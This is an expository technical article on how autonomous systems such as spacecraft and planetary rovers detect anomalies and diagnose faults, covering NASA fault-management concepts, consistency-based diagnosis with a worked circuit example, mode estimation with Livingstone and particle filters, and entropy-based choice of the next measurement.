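# How autonomous systems detect anomalies and diagnose their causes while running

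## What a diagnostic component does while a system runs

Runtime diagnosis is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that detect faults while operating, work out the cause and respond. Spacecraft, planetary rovers, drones, driverless cars and large software services all need some form of it. The diagnostic component, usually software, is the part of the system that detects anomalies and infers their causes. Spaceflight engineers call the wider discipline fault management.

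How much diagnosis a spacecraft must do on board depends on its distance from Earth and how quickly events unfold. According to NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), operators can do most of the diagnosis for Earth-orbiting satellites from the ground, but signal delays and fast events such as landings often rule out human help for deep-space probes. The handbook is an unapproved draft, though *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management* (Fitz, 2017) describes it as NASA's central authority on the field's vocabulary.

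*Particle Filters for Real-Time Fault Detection in Planetary Rovers* (Dearden and Clancy, 2002) describes a rover with a sensor that measures how much electric current a wheel draws. The current rises when the rover climbs, falls when it descends, and also changes when something in the wheel breaks. A high reading may therefore mean that the motor is failing, that the rover is climbing a steep slope, or that the wheel is fine and the sensor is wrong.

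### Anomalies, faults and failures

An *anomaly* is behaviour or data that departs from expectation, whether or not any part has broken. A *fault* is a defect in a hardware or software part that can cause wrong behaviour. A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what its job requires. The *root cause* is the fault, design error or environmental condition that started the chain of events that led to the anomaly. A *symptom* is an anomaly that is evidence of a root cause.

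NASA defines an anomaly as unexpected performance and a failure as unacceptable performance, so either can occur without the other. When a cooler runs out of coolant on schedule, the failure is expected and therefore isn't an anomaly. An odd pattern in a spacecraft's power draw is an anomaly but not a failure if the spacecraft loses no function.

Finding a root cause means tracing a failure back through a chain of causes. NASA uses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. Investigators traced the shuttle's breakup to an overheated, weakened wing, the overheating to a hole in the wing's leading edge, and the hole to foam that fell off the external tank during ascent. Many people considered the foam loss the cause, but to the tank's designers and the accident board it was another effect, and they still had to explain why the foam came off.

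An anomaly can occur without a fault. When the rover climbs a hill steeper than its software allows for, the current jumps even though the motor, gears and sensor are all sound. *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in a robot arm. Researchers added a payload to a joint and treated the changed pattern of motor current as the anomaly, although the joint was only carrying more weight.

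A fault can be present without causing an anomaly. If a parked rover has a broken gear in one wheel, its readings look normal until someone orders it to drive, because a healthy parked wheel doesn't turn either. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" if it has not yet produced an error in the system's state, and notes that most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. Normal readings are therefore weak evidence that a part is healthy unless the system has recently used it.

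Definitions of "fault" vary. Avižienis and colleagues include outside causes, such as radiation or an operator's mistake, while NASA uses the word only for causes inside the system. NASA's definition suits the rover better because the diagnostic component has to distinguish causes inside the rover from outside ones, such as a hill.

### From detection to confirmed recovery

A diagnostic component works in a loop of five steps, each using the output of the one before. If a recovery fails, the system returns to the first step.

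| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensor readings, recent commands, a limit or prediction for each reading | An alarm, with the readings behind it |
| Diagnose | The alarm, the recent history, a model of the parts | Candidates: sets of faults that would each explain all observations so far |
| Gather information | The candidates, the tests that are safe to run | New observations that rule out some candidates |
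| Respond | The remaining candidates, the goals, the time left | A repair, a workaround or a switch to simpler, safer behaviour |
| Confirm recovery | Readings from after the response, the readings a success should produce | A return to normal operation, or a new alarm |

Programs called monitors detect anomalies by watching the running system and raising an alarm when some condition holds. NASA divides detection into three parts. A threshold separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones. A filter then checks that a bad reading is real, often by waiting for three in a row, because noise or a cosmic ray can corrupt a single measurement. Finally, the monitor notifies the rest of the system.

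Setting the threshold requires deciding what "anomalous" means. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) lists three common meanings: a value can be extreme, lie far from nearly all other values, or conflict with a trusted model. The current on a steep hill may well be extreme, but if it is in the usual proportion to the slope, it fits the model and there is nothing to report. To check that proportion, a monitor needs to measure the slope as well as the current, for example with a tilt sensor.

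Older diagnostic programs worked with labels such as "nominal" and "off-nominal high", which monitors assigned to the raw readings. Dearden and Clancy point out that a monitor on a rover can't pick the right label without accounting for the terrain, so the monitor has to do the hard part of the diagnosis. Their own program works on the raw numbers and estimates the wheel's hidden mode, a discrete condition such as "idle" or "running with a broken gear".

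NASA divides diagnosis into isolation, which finds where the cause is, and identification, which finds what kind of cause it is. Often there isn't enough evidence to isolate the cause. NASA calls a group of components that can't be distinguished using the available alarms an ambiguity group. If the only evidence is a high current reading, the motor and its current sensor form one. Another candidate diagnosis is that the hill caused the reading and nothing is faulty.

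NASA's list of functions goes directly from diagnosis to decision, with no separate step for gathering information. The rover shows why that step should be separate. If the rover stops, a working current sensor should read almost zero, while one stuck on a high value will keep showing it. The rover can also compare its wheels, since a slope should raise the current in most of them and a bad motor in only one. Moving to flat ground would help too, but every extra metre on a failing motor may do further damage, so it is sometimes better to respond before the cause is known.

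According to NASA, a system can often respond effectively to a failure without identifying its cause, because taking the suspect component out of service works whatever has gone wrong inside it. Spacecraft routinely enter a safe mode before anyone understands the problem, stopping science observations to protect power and the radio link. This response changes the system's goal. NASA's other responses are recovery, which restores the lost function, such as by restarting a computer, and masking, which stops the effects of a failure from reaching the rest of the system. Three computers that vote on every result detect, isolate and mask a failure in a single mechanism, so these steps need not be separate pieces of software.

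Then a person or a program has to check whether the response worked. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a computer may first return to an earlier saved state and, if the error persists, try moving to a new state from which it can continue. The check also helps with diagnosis, because an error that comes back shows that the fault was not temporary. If a rover restarts a motor controller and the high current returns, the controller is less likely to be the cause than before, and the motor, the sensor or the hill is more likely.

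NASA also includes a slower task, model adjustment. Once engineers understand an anomaly, they reclassify it as normal behaviour, degradation or failure, and update the model to account for it if it recurs. The handbook warns that teams can get used to a warning sign and wrongly classify it as normal, as happened before the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

### Broken parts, wrong models and unexpected surroundings

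An alarm on the rover can come from a broken part, an error in the software or its model, or an environment outside the design assumptions (the conditions the designers relied on). Each cause needs a different remedy. If a gear is broken, the rover should stop driving that wheel. If the model is wrong, it needs to be corrected, but the hardware can keep running in the meantime. If the hill is too steep, the rover needs another route.

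Dearden and Clancy's work with recorded telemetry from the Marsokhod rover includes examples of a broken part and of a wrong model. NASA's Ames Research Center built the rover on a Russian chassis, with six independently driven wheels. The right rear wheel had a broken gear and just rolled along. Wheel 1 was healthy, but while the rover was idle, the program wrongly gave high probability to "premature action", a mode in which a command's effects appear before the command does. The model of an idle wheel allowed for too little noise in the readings, and the researchers judged that a small adjustment would remove the error.

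Model errors of this sort are hard to avoid in space. NASA notes that engineers cannot reproduce the operating environment on Earth, and that most spacecraft are one of a kind, which limits what engineers can learn from earlier models. Learned controllers complicate diagnosis further because their anomalies can be harmless and require no repair. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues describe a robot that reaches its goal in about the usual time even though its learned planner picks a route nobody has seen before.

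Gupta and colleagues define normal behaviour with a function *F*, which is valid only under a set of assumptions *A* about the environment and the intended operation. If a robot built for flat floors is on a ramp, *A* no longer holds, and *F* no longer describes the robot's normal behaviour. Gupta and colleagues criticised the robotic detectors of their day for checking for departures from *F* while ignoring *A*. One way to address this is to use monitors that check the assumptions directly.

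The distinction between a wrong model and an unexpected environment depends on the limits the designers wrote down. Suppose a rover is specified to climb 20-degree slopes. If its software raises a motor alarm on a 15-degree slope, the model is wrong. The same alarm on a 30-degree slope means the rover is in an environment it wasn't designed for. Without a written limit, engineers can't tell which description applies, which is a practical reason for NASA's advice to document the conditions under which a system has to work.

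A dirty sensor can be hard to classify, even with a careful scheme. Gupta and colleagues imagine a passing car splashing water over a laser scanner, which still works and correctly measures the water. Some hold that such data are never anomalous and only the interpretation is wrong, while others would discard the readings until the lens clears. Gupta and colleagues find the second approach more practical, which seems right for a robot that has to keep moving.

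### Measuring how well it works

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the condition it should signal is absent. A *missed detection* is a condition that occurs without an alarm. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the condition, or from the first moment it could show in the data, to the alarm. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to report. A warning on a steep hill is correct if the monitor is meant to report unusual current, but false if it is meant to report broken motors.

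In the Marsokhod recording, the rover sat idle and then received a command to drive. Dearden and Clancy's program tracked 10,000 weighted guesses about each wheel's condition, which could be any of 23 modes, 14 of them faults. With the probability of the gear fault set to its true value of 0.01, the first version of the program never detected the broken gear. Too few guesses included the fault, and those that did carried over the current and speed of a healthy driven wheel, which fitted the readings badly. With the probability raised tenfold, the program detected the fault within three steps of the command. A revised version, which always reserves some guesses for plausible faults, used the true probability and detected the fault in seven steps.

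Inflating the probability is faster, but it risks false alarms. Dearden and Clancy say a related method, which favours the states that matter most, is difficult to tune without producing too many false diagnoses. Their evidence comes from a short stretch of driving with one known fault, which isn't enough to judge how bad this trade-off is. It also doesn't test the problem of the hill. The model tracks each wheel's current and speed and how fast they change, but it has no variable for slope, so terrain can enter only as noise.

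Two ratios summarise performance over many cases:

- precision = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)
- recall = correct alarms / (correct alarms + missed detections)

Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Suppose a rover makes 1,010 drives, 10 of them with a failing motor, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9 of the 10 failing drives and 50 of the 1,000 healthy ones. Recall is 9/10, or 90%, and precision is 9/59, or about 15%. The monitor raises false alarms on only 5% of healthy drives, but most of its alarms are false because healthy drives are so much more common, a problem for every detector of rare faults.

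Gupta and colleagues report that high false-alarm rates overload operators and lower their trust in the robot. The usual remedy is to show an alarm only if it persists or recurs often enough, but this can suppress a genuine warning that occurs only once.

Waiting also delays the response. NASA describes a race between the spreading effects of a failure and the system's reaction, which includes sensor lag, data transmission, the computing cycle, the three-strikes filter, the decision and the response itself. All of this must take less than the time to criticality, the interval before the damage becomes irreversible. A less obvious failure can be worse than a dramatic one. A small propellant leak is harder to spot than a large one and may go unnoticed until the spacecraft has lost more fuel than it can spare.

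### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof covers every case that its model allows, including cases that no tester would think of, but it cannot show that the model matches the machine. If the equations leave out slopes, for example, a theorem about them does not establish how the machine will behave on a hill.

Benchmarks on recorded data let researchers run several methods on the same readings and compare their precision, recall and delay. The Marsokhod experiment is a small example. But recorded readings don't change in response to the system's actions, so researchers can't use them to find out whether stopping the wheel would have saved the rover. They can test this with fault injection, in which engineers introduce a known fault, in simulation or in hardware, and watch the whole loop run. Because the engineers know the fault, they can check whether the diagnosis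 is right. The results apply to the faults they chose, which tend to be the ones they already understood.

Flight trials show that a diagnostic component can work on the real machine, with its real delays and limited computer. Serious faults are rare in flight, so a successful trial is weak evidence of how often the component would miss one. Accident investigations are the best source of causes that nobody had listed, and investigators can trace a chain of events back through design decisions and management. But they are called in after failures, not when an alarm works, so accident reports can't be used to calculate a success rate.

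Literature surveys, such as the one by Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues covering work up to September 2022, show which methods researchers have tried and how loosely they use the word "anomaly". Readers have to look at the cited experiments for evidence that a method works.

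## Theory: finding causes from a model of correct behaviour

Diagnosis, the second step of the loop, starts from an alarm and produces candidate causes. One way to program it is to collect experts' rules of thumb, for example that a certain symptom comes from a certain part nine times out of ten. MYCIN, an early medical program, worked this way. Such rules depend on experience, and engineers have little experience with a new machine or a fault nobody has seen before.

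*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) describes an alternative that needs only a description of the machine and a record of what it did. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents a closely related theory and a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine. Researchers call the approach consistency-based diagnosis because a diagnosis must make the description consistent with the observations.

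### Conflicts and candidates

Reiter's theory takes three inputs. The system description, SD, is a set of logical sentences about how the parts connect and how each kind of part normally behaves. COMPONENTS is the list of parts, and OBS is the set of observations. Each sentence about behaviour applies only if the part is not "abnormal", which Reiter writes as AB. For example, if *x* is an adder and is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs. SD does not have to describe what an abnormal adder does.

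The program begins by assuming that no part is abnormal. If this contradicts the observations, it has to withdraw some of the assumptions until the contradiction disappears. Withdrawing all of them would usually work, but a diagnosis that every part is broken is no use to anyone. Reiter therefore defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of parts Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a part outside Δ}

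is consistent. "Minimal" means that no part can be left out of Δ. It does not mean that Δ has the fewest parts possible, so a diagnosis with two faults can stand beside one with a single fault.

Testing every set of parts soon becomes impractical, since five parts give 32 sets and thirty give more than a billion. A program can avoid this by using conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. At least one part in each conflict must therefore be faulty. A set that includes at least one part from every conflict is a *hitting set*, and Reiter's central theorem is that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. If a proposed diagnosis missed a conflict, all the parts in that conflict would have to be working, which is impossible. If it hits every conflict, the parts outside it do not contain a complete conflict, so they can all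 be working.

De Kleer and Williams illustrate this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Nobody has measured the intermediate values X, Y and Z.

| Part | What it computes | Value if every part works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

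The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12. The prediction that F is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Since F is 10, those three cannot all be working, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

G also leads to a conflict, even though it has the predicted value. If M1 and A1 work, X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4, whether or not M2 works. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 also works, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a second conflict. This derivation runs partly backwards through A1, from its output to one of its inputs. Signals in the circuit can't flow that way, but the equation F = X + Y can be solved for any of its three values.

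The program then builds candidates one conflict at a time. Before it has any readings, its only minimal candidate is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken. The first conflict rules this out and replaces it with [A1], [M1] and [M2]. The program keeps [A1] and [M1] because A1 and M1 also belong to the second conflict. Since M2 does not belong to it, the program extends [M2] with each part of the second conflict, which gives [A1,M2], [A2,M2], [M1,M2] and [M2,M3]. It drops [A1,M2] and [M1,M2] because A1 or M1 alone is enough. Four minimal candidates remain: [A1], [M1], [A2,M2] and [M2,M3].

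Each of them implies particular hidden values. If A1 is broken, it outputs 10 for 6 + 6. If M1 is broken, it outputs 4. Under [M2,M3], M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, and the two errors cancel at G. Under [A2,M2], M2 outputs 4 and A2 outputs 12 for 4 + 6.

Any set of broken parts that includes one of the four minimal candidates is also a candidate, because adding more broken parts to an explanation never contradicts the readings. This leaves 27 of the 32 possible sets. The two measurements have ruled out only five: no fault at all, M2 alone, A2 alone, M3 alone, and A2 together with M3. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, a given single fault is about a hundred times as likely as a given pair, so [A1] and [M1] are the leading explanations. Telling those two apart takes another measurement.

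### From the theorem to a program

Reiter also published an algorithm for finding the hitting sets, but it had a bug. The algorithm builds a tree, labelling the root with one conflict and drawing a branch for each part in that conflict. It labels each further node with a conflict that contains none of the parts on the path to that node. A path ends when no such conflict remains. To save work, the algorithm closes a node if another node already leads to the same answer. It also cuts off branches when it finds a smaller conflict inside one it has already used.

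Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that these two shortcuts can interfere with each other. Their example has the conflicts {a,b}, {b,c}, {a,c}, {b,d} and {b}. Reiter's algorithm closes one route to the diagnosis {a,b} because a second route exists, then cuts off the second route when it finds the conflict {b}, so it misses the diagnosis. Their revised algorithm uses a graph in which two branches can lead to the same node, so removing one branch does not remove the node. They proved that it finds every minimal hitting set.

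The bug matters only if the reasoning program supplies conflicts that are not minimal, which de Kleer and Williams's method does not allow. The bug did not affect Reiter's theorem, but a user of the original algorithm could still have missed the true cause, because the theorem's proof covers what counts as a diagnosis, not the software that computes it.

Reiter states his definition in first-order logic, where no program can decide in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent. For digital circuits, checking consistency means solving Boolean equations, which a computer can always do given enough time. In other domains, a program may have to use incomplete reasoning. According to de Kleer and Williams, a program using their scheme that misses a contradiction will also miss a conflict and keep some candidates it should have dropped, but it will never drop one it should have kept.

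### Fault models and the "unknown" mode

The circuit example used no description of how a multiplier breaks. Once the program stops assuming that M1 works, M1's output can be anything, which covers a cracked chip, a short circuit and any fault that nobody has thought of. For a one-of-a-kind spacecraft, this is a great advantage over a list of known faults. The drawback is that the logic does not rank plausible explanations above absurd ones.

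Knowledge of how parts fail can rule out some of these explanations. Reiter's logic allows a sentence that lists every way a type of part can fail. Suppose engineers believe that a multiplier can fail only by having its output stuck at zero. Then X and Y can each be only 0 or 6, and a working A1 could produce only 0, 6 or 12. Since F is 10, A1 must be broken, so this fault model reduces the four minimal candidates to one.

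Now suppose M1 has a fault outside the list. One bit of its output is wrong, so it produces 4 (binary 100) instead of 6 (binary 110). The readings are the same, and the program still identifies A1 as faulty, although A1 is healthy. Adding fault models makes a diagnosis more precise, but it can also make the diagnosis wrong if the list of faults is incomplete.

Giving each part an extra "unknown" mode, with a low probability and no constraints on behaviour, guards against this. In the example, it would keep [M1] low on the list until more evidence came in. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, used unknown modes when they tested Livingstone, a diagnosis and recovery program for spacecraft, on a standard set of digital circuits. Each part could be "ok", "stuck at 1", "stuck at 0" or "unknown". They set the probability of the stuck modes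 at 0.099 and that of the unknown mode at 0.002, so the program considered known faults long before unknown ones.

### Tracking modes over time

De Kleer and Williams assumed that a value stays the same once someone has measured it. This excludes intermittent faults and any part whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier. A spacecraft valve violates this assumption because it opens and closes on command, can stick, and may later come free. The program has to re-estimate the valve's mode after every command and reading, which is called mode estimation.

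The standard method keeps a probability for each possible mode of the system and updates it with Bayes' rule:

B(S′) = η · P(o | S′) · Σ P(S′ | S, u) · B(S)

Here B(S) is the current probability of mode S, *u* is the latest command and *o* is the latest observation. The sum over every mode S the system could have been in gives the probability of each new mode S′ after the command, before the program takes the observation into account. Multiplying by P(o | S′) then gives more weight to the modes in which that observation is likely, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

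Suppose a closed valve receives a command to open. It opens with probability 0.99 and sticks closed with probability 0.01. A flow sensor then reads "no flow", which it does 5% of the time when the valve is open and 95% of the time when it is closed. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for "open" and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for "stuck closed". Dividing the second product by their sum shows that the probability that the valve is stuck has risen from 1% to 16%. If the valve stays in the same mode, a second "no flow" reading raises the probability to 78%, and a third to 99%.

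This does the same job as a filter that waits for three bad readings in a row, except that the number of readings needed depends on how rare the fault is and how reliable the sensor is. The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. A sensor stuck on "no flow" would produce the same three readings, so the model must also include modes for the sensor itself.

#### Searching for likely modes

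The sum in Bayes' rule is easy to write out for one valve, but a whole spacecraft has too many combinations of component modes. Williams and Nayak modelled Newmaap, a simulated, scaled-down version of the Saturn probe Cassini, which had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each. That allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Livingstone avoids listing them all by searching for the most probable combinations that fit the latest readings.

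In Livingstone's model, each component has one normal transition for each situation and one or more failure transitions, all with probabilities. For example, a valve driver that is "off" normally goes to "on" when it receives the "on" command, but it may go to "failed" instead. Livingstone looks for explanations with a method called conflict-directed best-first search. It starts with the most probable combination of transitions, usually the one in which every component made its normal transition. It works out the consequences by unit propagation, a fast procedure that repeatedly fills in any value for which only one option remains. If the result contradicts a reading, the assignments responsible form a conflict, and the program skips every other combination that contains the same conflict. It tries the rest in order of probability, so the first combinations consistent with the readings are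 the most probable explanations.

It applies Bayes' rule only roughly. A combination that contradicts the reading gets a likelihood of zero, and one that logically implies the reading gets a likelihood of one. In many cases the model allows the reading without requiring it, so the likelihood lies between zero and one. Williams and Nayak wrote that estimating it was difficult and needed more research.

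In each of seven failure scenarios on Newmaap, Livingstone checked 4 to 16 combinations in 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time and kept two or three explanations. Williams and Nayak point out that spacecraft often have too few sensors to identify a single explanation, because sensors add weight. In a wider demonstration, Livingstone and two companion programs got Newmaap into orbit around Saturn despite half a dozen or more failures, including bugs in the simulator. This led NASA to choose Livingstone for the Deep Space One probe. These results are good evidence that the search is fast enough to use, but seven scenarios can't show how often it would miss the true cause.

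Livingstone carries forward only the likeliest histories, so it may discard the true one if that history looks improbable at first. The program cannot then recover it from later readings.

#### Particle filters for raw sensor readings

Livingstone reasons with labels such as "high" and "low", so another program has to turn the raw readings into labels first. Particle filters, which Dearden and Clancy used on the Marsokhod rover, work directly on the readings.

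A quantity such as current can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot list all the states and add up their probabilities. A particle filter approximates the answer with a few thousand samples called particles. Each particle is one complete guess about the system, for example that a wheel's gear is broken and that its motor is drawing a certain current at a certain speed. At every time step the filter updates the particles as follows:

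1. It picks a new mode for each particle at random, using the transition probabilities.
2. It calculates new values for the current and speed from the equations for that mode, and adds random noise.
3. It gives the particle a weight according to how probable the actual sensor reading would be if the guess were true.
4. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, so that guesses with high weights get copied and those with low weights tend to die out.

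The filter estimates each mode's probability as the share of particles in that mode. It needs no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable readings, because a reading that is slightly off lowers a particle's weight only slightly.

The method handles rare faults poorly, as the Marsokhod test showed. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, a filter with 10,000 particles has only about a 1% chance of including it in any particle at a given step. If no particle includes the fault, the filter estimates its probability as zero, however well it would explain the readings.

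Unknown modes are also harder to handle with continuous quantities, because an estimator needs equations to predict the next reading and an unknown mode has none. In *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes*, Hofbaur and Williams analysed which quantities depend on which others and built partial filters, which can keep estimating the rest of the system when one component's behaviour is unknown.

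### Doing the search before launch

The search finishes quickly when everything is normal, because the first combination passes. When something breaks, the program has to try more combinations, so it is slowest when an answer is most urgent. *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, by Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), describes Mini-ME, a program that does this work in advance. They tested it on a simulated, simplified power system for Endurance, a lunar rover that NASA has proposed.

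The model has two variables. Charge Rate can be "nominal", "not charging", "abnormally low" or "higher than nominal". Activity Rate, which describes how much power the rover uses, can be "background", "nominal", lower than expected or higher than expected. Before the run, a compiler lists all combinations of these modes and removes the physically impossible ones. It then stores the probability of every transition and every observation in a file. While the rover operates, Mini-ME only has to apply Bayes' rule to the stored numbers.

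The simulator represents a lithium-ion battery that powers driving, communications and heating. In the fault test, Gomez and colleagues added an unexpected 1.5-ohm load when the rover began to drive, about 70 seconds into the run, and removed it about 25 seconds later. Mini-ME changed its estimate to "higher than expected load" for that period, then back to normal driving. The estimate was correct, but it describes an operating condition and doesn't identify the root cause, which could be a short circuit or, on a real rover, a steep hill.

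The researchers also tested Mini-ME with wrong observations. At each time step, each of the two labels had a 10% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring one, so that a "nominal" load might appear as "higher than expected". Mini-ME coped well when its model allowed for such errors. The estimate sometimes jumped to a wrong mode but soon recovered. When the model treated every observation as certain, the estimate followed the false labels. The same difference appeared when the researchers combined false labels with the extra load. Allowing for errors makes the program react more slowly to real changes, because it needs more evidence first.

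For comparison, Gomez and colleagues wrote two search programs modelled on Livingstone. One checks consistency by unit propagation, as Livingstone did, and the other uses Z3, a modern general-purpose logic solver. They ran all the programs on the same fault scenario.

| Program | Inference time (seconds) | Extra memory at peak (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ME, observations treated as certain | 0.0085 | 0.24 |
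| Mini-ME, allowing for observation errors | 0.0537 | 0.2 |
| Search with unit propagation | 1.8848 | 1.8 |
| Search with Z3 | 6.6815 | 1.8 |

The version of Mini-ME that treats observations as certain was about 220 and 790 times as fast as the two searches, which fits Gomez and colleagues' description of Mini-ME as two to three orders of magnitude faster. The version that tolerates errors, which a real rover would need, was about 35 and 125 times as fast. That is still a large gain, but the study does not show that Mini-ME is also more accurate. It plots the estimated mode over time but gives no error rate for Mini-ME or the searches. Gomez and colleagues also set the thresholds and probabilities by hand from runs of the same simulator that they used for the tests, which makes the task easier than it would be on a real rover.

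Whether the method scales is a bigger question. Two variables with four modes each give at most 16 combinations, and few methods would do better than a table at that size. Ten such variables would give about a million combinations and twenty about a trillion, before the compiler removes the impossible ones. Compilation makes the running time predictable, but it still depends on the size of the table. Engineers would have to split a full spacecraft model into smaller ones that don't interact too strongly. Gomez and colleagues leave scaling and distributing Mini-ME to future work.

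### When the model is wrong

All of these methods can give the wrong cause if the model is wrong. De Kleer and Williams explicitly assume that the model is correct during troubleshooting, and they attribute every difference between prediction and measurement to a broken part. Suppose that someone built their circuit with M1 connected to B and C instead of A and C. M1 then correctly computes 2 × 2 = 4, F is 10 and G is 12. These readings match the original example, so the program produces the same four candidates. But every part works, so replacing M1 would not change the readings.

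The program may also give no warning that its model is wrong. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists whenever SD and OBS are consistent without any assumption about which parts work. If an abnormal part can do anything, this condition is easy to meet, so a wrong model will usually yield a diagnosis instead of an error message. Belard, Pencolé and Combacau, in *Defining and exploring properties in diagnostic systems*, call the model the "believed system" and argue that it can differ from the real one in many ways.

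One response is to have the program treat more of the model's assumptions as possibly false. In de Kleer and Williams's theory, a "component" can be anything the program assumes to be in order, including a connection or the absence of short circuits. If the connection between input A and M1 counts as a component, it belongs to both conflicts and becomes a single-fault candidate alongside A1 and M1. Similarly, if a rover's model includes the slope of the ground as something that may be outside its normal range, "steep hill" can be one of the explanations for a high current. However, each addition lengthens the list of candidates, and the method covers only the errors that somebody thought to include.

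Unknown modes protect against an incomplete list of faults, but not against a mistake in the description of correct behaviour. In the miswired circuit, the program would assign the unknown mode to a healthy part. But if a program repeatedly diagnoses unknown modes, or several unlikely faults at once, engineers have a reason to check the model.

Williams and Nayak offer another defence against errors in the model, which is to make it less detailed. A model that predicts only whether thrust is present or absent won't cause a false alarm over a small error in a pressure value. They base this on experience with copiers, digital systems and spacecraft propulsion, and give no measurements of how much error such models tolerate. A coarse model also can't detect a slow leak until the leak is big enough to move a value into a different category, and it doesn't protect against errors in how the model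 connects components.

Engineers can also test models against data before relying on them. In *A Framework For Assessing Diagnostics Model Fidelity*, Provan and Feldman proposed measures for comparing diagnostic models and applied them to a benchmark system of tanks. They argue that only measures from information theory capture how well a model reproduces real data, and they found little earlier work on comparing models. Such tests are most useful for machines with a long operating record, which a new spacecraft doesn't have.

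The most direct reply is to diagnose the diagnostic system itself. In *A Theory of Meta-Diagnosis*, Belard and colleagues developed a way to do this that allows for faults in the model, the observations and the diagnostic algorithm. The process needs some sign that the diagnostic system has broken a requirement. In the miswired circuit, an engineer could get one by replacing all five parts with tested ones. F would still be 10, no candidate would be left, and the error would have to lie in the model, the measurements or the algorithm. A spacecraft can do something similar only where it carries a spare. If the anomaly persists after the switch to a backup unit, the original unit was probably not the cause.

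## Theory: choosing the next measurement or test

The readings from the circuit of multipliers and adders left two leading candidates, a broken adder A1 and a broken multiplier M1. Diagnosis often stalls like this. Engineers usually place sensors where a controller needs them (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019, *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*), and faults may not show there.

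The next step is to collect more evidence. In *sequential diagnosis*, a person or program takes one measurement at a time and uses each result to choose the next. In *active diagnosis*, the system also takes actions, such as stopping a wheel, to find out which candidate diagnosis is correct.

### Entropy and the one-step rule

De Kleer and Williams measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the candidate probabilities:

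H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that candidate *i* is the true one. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two equally likely candidates and 0.23 for a split of 94% to 6%. The formula comes from the number of steps a search takes. Finding a candidate of probability *p* by repeated halving takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/*p*), so H is proportional to the average number of steps still needed.

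Their rule considers every measurement the program could take next. For each one, it averages the entropy that would remain over the possible results, weighted by how probable each result is, and it picks the measurement with the lowest average. The program can rank the options without working out any new candidate probabilities, using this cost:

$(xᵢ) = Σₖ p(xᵢ = vᵢₖ) log p(xᵢ = vᵢₖ) + p(Uᵢ) log m + 1

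- xᵢ is a quantity the program could measure, such as X in the circuit, and vᵢ₁ to vᵢₘ are its *m* possible values.
- p(xᵢ = vᵢₖ) is the probability of getting one particular value. It is the total probability of the candidates that predict this value, plus an equal share of the probability of those that predict nothing.
- The sum is negative, and it is lowest when the possible results are equally likely. A measurement whose result is hard to guess therefore gets a low cost.
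- Uᵢ is the set of candidates that predict no value for xᵢ. The term p(Uᵢ) log m raises the cost again, because a surprising result teaches little if the candidates made no prediction. If none of them predicted anything, this term would cancel the sum exactly.
- The 1 keeps most costs positive and doesn't affect the ranking. A cost of 1 means that the measurement would provide no information.

In a chain of four inverters (parts that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1), the rule selects the measurements an engineer might choose. If only the input is known, it selects the final output, since a fault in any of the four inverters could make that output wrong. If the output is wrong, it selects the midpoint next. If the first inverter is more likely to fail than the others, the best point moves towards it.

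### The circuit, one measurement at a time

De Kleer and Williams put two faults in their example circuit. M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G. They gave the program only each part's probability of failure (.01) and the number of possible values for each quantity (16).

| Latest result | Leading candidates | Cost of each remaining measurement |
|---|---|---|
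| None | No fault, .951 | F and G .88; X, Y and Z .95 |
| F = 10 | [A1], [M1] and [M2], .323 each | G .28; X and Y .34; Z .95 |
| G = 12 | [A1] and [M1], .478 each | X .28; Y .94; Z .97 |
| X = 6 | [A1], .942 | Y .90; Z .94 |
| Y = 4 | [A2,M2] and [M2,M3] | Only Z remains |
| Z = 6 | [A2,M2], .970 | None remain |

Once F and G are known, X is by far the best value to measure next, because it is 6 if A1 is broken but 4 if M1 is broken. Y and Z should both be 6 in either case, so measuring one of them would probably leave both faults possible.

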